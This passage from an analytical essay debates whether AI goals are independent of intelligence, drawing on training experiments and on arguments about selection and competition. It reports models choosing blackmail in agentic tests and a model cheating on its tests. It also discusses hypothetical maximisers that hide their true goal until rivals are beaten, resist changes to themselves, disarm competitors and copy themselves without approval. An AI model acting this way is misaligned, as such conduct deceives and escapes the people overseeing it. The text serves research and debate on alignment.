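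The first training data closely resembled the test. It consisted of about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI could have done something unethical for the sake of its goal but didn't. Training on them reduced the rate of misaligned actions only slightly. Transcripts in which the AI also explained its decision in terms of its values worked much better. The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

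| Training data | Amount of text, in tokens | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice reached the same rate as training on the similar scenarios, with 1/28 as many tokens (words or parts of words). It also led to better behaviour in a separate, broader assessment. The rate depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

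These figures measure how much training text it took for a model to acquire a behaviour. They vary by a factor of 28 for supposedly the same objective, so the amount must depend on something besides the goal and the world model. Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure whether the better-behaved models were slower or less capable, which would have been evidence about how efficiently a model can hold the goal.

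They think pre-training played a large part in the original failures. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. In the test scenarios, where the model acted on its own with software tools, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned about AI behaviour in pre-training, including from science fiction. In one scenario, the model behaved worse when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments on a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

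Documents can change what a model learns from later fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the principles they should follow before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. This supports the reply that a trainer can add what a model's ontology lacks and then point to it. It also shows how much a model's existing representations affect what it learns from training.

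However, Anthropic's Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Earlier, training on scenarios that resembled the test had lowered the rate of misaligned actions in the test without reducing misalignment in assessments of other situations.

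The effects of training on bad medical advice, by contrast, spread to other subjects. The difference may be because the bad advice contradicted almost everything the model would normally have said, and a general change of character was the simplest way to fit it. Before any extra training, Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78 per cent of the test scenarios, so most examples of good behaviour required little change to its general character. Whatever the reason, training doesn't always move a model towards the broadest objective it can represent.

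### Familiar goals get cheaper

The TinyLoRA experiments favour the constant-overhead reply, because larger models needed fewer trained parameters to acquire an objective. The emergent misalignment experiments favour the claim that a learned ontology constrains goals, because training moved the model towards an objective it already represented. These findings are compatible, because a model with a rich set of concepts can acquire a familiar objective through a tiny update that only has to select among those concepts. For the same reason, ambiguous training is likely to move the model towards a familiar objective.

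Arbitrary goals are unlikely to need fewer trained numbers in larger models. The goal based on 20,000 coin tosses, for example, would still take about 20,000 bits to describe, or at least 1,250 trained numbers of 16 bits each, whether the model has a billion weights or a trillion. In a model with 7.6 billion weights, that is about one trained number for every six million weights, so the constant-overhead reply holds for memory even with this goal.

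But if familiar objectives need fewer and fewer numbers as scale increases, while arbitrary ones always need at least 1,250, the ratio between them grows. If training favours short descriptions, as a simplicity prior does, this could strongly affect which objective a model acquires.

How far this preference constrains a trainer depends on the data. Soligo and Turner overcame it with a penalty and additional examples, and Li and colleagues influenced it with documents. Neither method shows how the effort changes with model size, because a larger model might both favour familiar objectives more strongly and understand the exceptions better. To find out, researchers could train models of several sizes on a familiar objective and a deliberately unnatural one, to the same level of success, and compare the data and computation each took. To measure the effects of holding each objective as well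 as the effort of learning it, they could test the models' other abilities and see which objective survives further training on unrelated material.

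## Agents with cheap and costly goals in competition

A handicap that hardly matters to an agent on its own can make it lose to a rival without that handicap. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, bases its argument on this kind of competition. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, and that a superintelligence could understand human morality without adopting it. But it argues that we shouldn't expect such a maximiser to win when agents have to survive, improve themselves and compete, because the advantage lies with agents whose goals lead directly to more intelligence, more options and better world models. It also argues that if goals converge on anything, they are likely to converge on the pursuit of intelligence itself.

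The essay names five things that a paperclip maximiser has to do to stay in the contest:

- learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to win
- keep the concept of a paperclip coherent while its ontology changes
- go on treating paperclips as its final goal after it realises that the goal is an accident of its training
- resist changes to itself that would make its motivation more adaptable
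- defend its future against rivals that pursue general capability directly

A rival that wants only intelligence also has to learn physics and defend itself, so these tasks don't put the maximiser at a disadvantage. The rival may also have some trouble with concepts. One commenter pointed out that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, such as learning different areas of mathematics. The rival would have to decide which of them count, and perhaps decide again when its ontology changed. The maximiser has the extra work of translating a human-scale idea like bent wire and protecting a goal that doesn't help it compete.

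### Ends that began as means

The essay takes much of this view from Nick Land, a British philosopher who attacked orthogonality in blog posts in the 2010s. Land starts from the drives that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources, which help with almost any final goal. Defenders of orthogonality accept that most agents will have these drives as means, but Land holds that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", in a passage that Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017). He argues that nature has never produced a final value "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". Loyalty, for example, may have helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and people now value it for its own sake.

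Pollack finds this account of where values come from plausible but rejects Land's conclusion. He argues that if nature has no purposes of its own, people are free to choose whatever goals they like, including the health and happiness of human societies. Land's account also allows that an agent trained to make paperclips for an office could come to want them for their own sake, even though people want them as a means of holding paper together. People came to value loyalty for its own sake in the same way. To rule out the paperclip case, Land needs a further claim about which of the means that become ends survive.

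*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* agrees with Taylor that goals shift as intelligence grows, but follows Land in holding that the shift has a direction. As weak evidence, it cites the human urge to explore the next valley, which has grown into a wish to map the cosmic microwave background. This shows that an old drive can be directed at new objects, but not that every drive turns into a drive for intelligence. The essay's other examples include birth control, monasteries and concern for dead strangers.

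Land bases his own argument for a direction on competition between agents. He imagines that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would greatly increase his intelligence but might change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. An agent that refuses such pills keeps its values but falls behind agents that take them. One critic replied that Gandhi has other options, such as looking for a way to become more intelligent with less risk to his values. But searching takes time, and an agent that has to search before every upgrade is delayed each time.

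### Lost time and lost growth

Suppose two agents, one of them a paperclip maximiser, start at the same size and double every period. If the maximiser loses one period at the start, perhaps while it works out what a paperclip is in its new ontology, it will always be half its rival's size, because both keep doubling at the same rate.

Now suppose that the maximiser loses no time at the start, but its goal cuts its growth rate by 5 per cent in every period. It then doubles 19 times while its rival doubles 20 times. After t periods, its size relative to its rival's is

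2^(0.95t) / 2^t = 2^(−0.05t)

This is one half after 20 periods and 1/1,024 after 200, so the rival would eventually overcome any initial lead. If the maximiser started about a thousand times as large as its rival, the rival would catch up after 200 periods.

A maximiser can also perform extra operations in every period without falling far behind its rival. Suppose the number of extra operations stays the same, and that they cut the maximiser's growth by 5 per cent in the first period. The maximiser roughly doubles in size each period, so the same operations cut its growth by about 2.5 per cent in the second, 1.25 per cent in the third, and so on. These losses add up to a tenth of one doubling, which leaves the maximiser at about 93 per cent of its rival's size.

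| Cost to the maximiser | Relative size after 20 periods | Relative size after 200 periods |
|---|---|---|
| A delay of one period at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Growth rate 5% lower in every period | 50% | 0.1% |
| Growth rate 0.1% lower in every period | 99% | 87% |
| A fixed number of operations per period, which lowers growth by 5% at first | 93% | 93% |

The selection argument therefore works only if the maximiser must repeatedly do extra work that grows as fast as the agent does. Translating every predicted outcome could be such work, if a larger agent considers more outcomes in more detail. Searching for a new translator after each ontology shift is more like a series of delays. If agents double in size each period and each search takes a tenth of a period, ten shifts would leave the maximiser at half its rival's size. The ratio would then stay the same unless there were more shifts.

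Extra computation also slows growth by a smaller percentage than the increase in computation, because an agent needs energy, materials and time to build things too. If thinking takes up a tenth of each period, 5 per cent more thinking lengthens the period by only 0.5 per cent, and the maximiser takes about 200 periods to fall to half its rival's size.

Agents also cannot keep doubling in size for long. The observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of ordinary matter, so an agent that began with one kilogram would run out before its 180th doubling. Long before that, the speed of travel would limit its growth. If two agents expand through space in different directions and one moves 5 per cent more slowly, it fills 0.95³, or 86 per cent, of the volume the other does, however long they continue. A recurring handicap is therefore most dangerous while agents are still growing exponentially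 and competing for the same resources.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* doesn't estimate the size of the handicap, but it lists observations that would count against its view:

- Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major ontology shifts.
- Systems that modify themselves protect arbitrary inherited goals and don't drift towards expanding their options.
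- Agents that pursue intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments.
- Reflection doesn't tend to destabilise narrow goals in people or AIs.
- A single agent locks in a simple goal before selection can act on it. (The author says this would make the view much less comforting, even if it were right about the long run.)

Only the contests between agents would directly test whether one kind of goal is a competitive handicap. The other tests mostly measure whether goals last, and a goal can be unstable without slowing an agent down. A change of goal would also support the essay only if it went in the direction the essay predicts. Soligo and Turner's narrow model became generally misaligned with further training, but they didn't find that it had started to pursue intelligence.

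### Acting like the rival until the end

A paperclip maximiser doesn't have to think about paperclips while it is competing. An agent with any goal can copy whatever its most successful rival does, and use the resources for its own purposes only at the end. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this argument in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (July 2025), and calls it the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he takes from Christiano.

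Postponing translation would remove most of the burden it places on the maximiser. While the maximiser gathers energy and matter, it doesn't need to know how many paperclips each plan would produce, as long as it avoids plans that would make the matter useless. It can store its goal with the old ontology and leave both unchanged through any number of ontology shifts. When the contest is over, it has to translate the goal once, from the old ontology to the latest one. This might be harder than any single translation along the way, but by then no rival can take advantage of the delay.

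*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that the maximiser could do science and hoard computing power "for now", but argues that selection also tests whether an agent's motivation holds up under reflection, ontology shifts and surprises. An agent can easily store a description of its goal, but it also has to ensure that each new version of itself will still act on that goal. One participant in the discussion imagined a mind in which a simple component scores possible futures while the other components grow more intelligent. Those components could develop drives of their own and work around the scoring component, much as people often act against the drives evolution gave them.

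Carlsmith lists several ways strategy stealing could fail. A rival that doesn't care what its successors value can skip the work the maximiser does to keep its values from drifting. Some agents may have rules against lying or stealing, or something fragile to protect, such as human bodies. These constraints would handicap an agent with good values more than one that only wants paperclips.

Carlsmith's hardest case is a rival he compares to locusts, which wants only to spread and consume as fast as possible. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. The maximiser can't do the same without destroying the matter it wants to turn into paperclips. Two agents that both want to use the galaxy could agree not to waste it, but the locusts have no reason to agree, since they want to burn things. If the two sides expanded in separate directions, a maximiser 1 per cent slower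 would still get 97 per cent of the locusts' volume. The danger is greater if the locusts attack. Carlsmith says the outcome depends on the physics of space colonisation, including whether defence is easier than attack, and he is sceptical of people who are confident that it is.

Arbital's reply about subagents that hoard resources implies that the maximiser would gain nothing by creating locusts of its own. But someone else might still create them.

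The maximiser also has to stop postponing paperclip production eventually. If a capable rival is always waiting, any steel the maximiser turns into paperclips is steel it can't use to keep up, so it may never be safe to begin. Its strategy works only if it wins, makes a binding agreement with its rivals, or holds territory that is much easier to defend than to attack.

### Winning before selection can act

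An agent with a costly goal might also win before its slower growth leaves it far behind. With growth 5 per cent lower, the maximiser still has 71 per cent of its rival's size after ten periods. A lucky discovery or an earlier start could easily make up for that gap. If the maximiser then disarmed everyone else, no rival could take advantage of its slower growth.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this the strongest objection and "the real crux". It answers that the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, keep its descendants under control, and watch for new threats, some of which it can't fully model. It also argues that such a winner is unlikely, since it would have to be reflective enough to conquer everyone but never notice that its goal was an artefact of training. It adds that real neural networks are messy physical systems, unlike the idealised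 agents that protect their utility functions perfectly.

Needing intelligence doesn't by itself threaten a paperclip maximiser's goal. If the maximiser must be intelligent to keep power, it has a good reason to become or stay intelligent, and it can use the resources of everything it controls to do so. It could also notice where its goal came from and still want paperclips, just as people enjoy sugar no less after learning that evolution gave them a taste for it.

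Controlling descendants is a more serious problem, because failing to do so could bring selection back. If the winner sends out a million probes and one stops pursuing paperclips, that probe might grow faster than the rest. The others would then have to find and stop it while it was still small. Whether they could keep doing this forever depends on how reliably the winner can copy its goal and how well it can monitor its copies. A commenter on a draft of the essay thought this would be impossible for goals with hidden contradictions but possible for easy, narrow ones, which an engineer could specify exactly and build into a chip. If so, a simple goal like making paperclips would be among the easiest to preserve.

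### When simple agents win

The growth model treats resources spent on thinking like resources spent on anything else. An agent that devotes 5 per cent of its resources to thinking has to use the other 95 per cent at least 5.3 per cent more effectively to keep up with one that devotes none. Selection therefore favours intelligence only while the gain in effectiveness makes up for the resources used for thinking.

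One commenter on the essay cited ants, which are very successful because they fit their surroundings so well. Small software agents might do even better, since they could copy themselves using almost no resources and steal useful mechanisms from competitors much more reliably than animals can through DNA. Huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might then beat a few very intelligent ones. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with people to rule the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

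Another critic argued that intelligence could eventually stop being an advantage. Thinking uses energy, and greater intelligence has often opened up new sources of energy. But if physics allows only a limited number of inventions, agents may eventually make them all. After that, the fittest agent could be the simplest one that can still copy itself and consume what is left, much like Carlsmith's locusts. Defenders of Land's view replied that intelligence has been an advantage so far, as humanity's dominance over other animals suggests, and that good strategy could matter more in a war than having more probes.

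Either side could be right about a particular environment. But if intelligence ever stops being worth the resources it takes, an agent that wants it for its own sake will keep pursuing it and fall behind, while an agent that wants it only for making paperclips can stop. Competition would then favour the paperclip maximiser over the predicted winner in the essay.

### Possible agents and likely ones

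Several commenters denied that the essay contradicts the orthogonality thesis, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky stated the thesis about possible agents, not likely ones. One commenter said that even the strong form describes what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch, in a universe with no competing agents. It doesn't imply that competition would produce every goal equally often, a claim the commenter called trivially false. The commenter wasn't sure that the strong form is true, and suggested testing it against an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. That goal is simple to state, but the agent might be far harder to build than the short description suggests.

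The essay separates the logical claim that a genius paperclip maximiser could exist from the "empirical" claim that such goals are a plausible result of real training and competition. It rejects only the empirical claim, but it calls its target "strong orthogonality", a term that already has an established meaning. Its author and some supporters replied that people often use the orthogonality thesis to draw conclusions about the AIs we are likely to get. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents thought the thesis implies at most an extremely weak relationship between intelligence and final goals, but the sample is too small to show how common this reading is.

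In the growth model, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A maximiser that grows 0.1 per cent more slowly than its rivals could be almost as capable at any given size and still lose in the end. It would count as a success for orthogonality by Yudkowsky's looser test of 95 per cent efficiency, and its eventual defeat would support the essay. But if holding the goal kept using up resources in proportion to the agent's size, that would be a difficulty even without rivals, though competition would make it easier to see. If the essay could show this, it would have an argument against the strong form as Christiano understood it.

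### Goals and world models that evolve together

So far, the maximiser has had a goal that fits badly with its world model. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* argues that selection acts on goals and world models together, which is a reason to expect few agents to start out this way. Animals want food, warmth and company, which their world models can represent. They don't want to spread their genes, but pursuing these things usually had that effect. The essay predicts a similar relationship between how developers train an AI, the concepts it acquires and the goals it represents. It describes this as encouraging for AI safety, because it narrows the range of agents that training is likely to produce, and calls for a general science of selection to work out the details.

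If this is right, an agent trained to make paperclips would have paperclips among its basic concepts, so its goal would take little computation to represent from the start. It would need extra computation to translate the goal only when it developed beyond the conditions it was trained in. Selection of this kind also has no single direction, since worms evolved small world models with goals to match and are still thriving.

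One commenter doubted that the argument carries over from animals to language models, because a model trained to cheat on its tests doesn't need to settle on one set of beliefs that justifies cheating. It could explain its behavior as that of a security consultant or of a genie that takes wishes too literally, whichever was more convenient.

Francis Heylighen makes a stronger case for joint selection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, from August 2026. He argues that an intelligent agent needs values to direct its attention. A game of chess with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, too many for any computer to check, and the real world offers far more possibilities. Animals cope because evolution has given them many partial values that filter out most options in advance. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison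 can kill it. Heylighen concludes that an agent with one fixed goal and no such filters would get lost among the possibilities. An agent trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips might replace wood with metal because of termites, then replace the metal with concrete because of rust, then look for threats to the concrete.

Heylighen's argument shows that an agent needs filters, but not that the filters have to be final values. Chess programs can't check every sequence of moves either, yet they play better than any person while pursuing the single goal of winning. They rely on learned or programmed judgements about which moves deserve attention, which serve that goal and don't compete with it. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn that rust matters and most birds' nests don't. Learning such filters takes experience, and some of them may be of little use for another goal. The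 argument therefore supports the view that changing an agent's goal takes substantial resources, but it doesn't show that one goal takes more resources to hold than another.

Heylighen also thinks that language models avoid the problem because they learn human values along with human knowledge. In his view, they choose each step because it is plausible in context, so a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material. But models trained on a vast amount of human writing still sometimes chose blackmail in fictional tests, which suggests that learning from human writing doesn't instill human values as reliably as he thinks.

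Although Heylighen and Land both reject orthogonality, they expect selection to produce opposite kinds of AI. Land expects the drives for survival and power to take over. Heylighen says those drives come from natural selection, because organisms had to compete for resources. People instead keep the AI systems that are useful to them, which he says makes AI more likely to be submissive and flatter its users than to seek control. On this view, a language model that cared only about intelligence would be at a disadvantage, because its developers would retrain or replace it. Land's kind of competition would begin only if AIs could obtain their own resources and copy themselves without anyone's approval.
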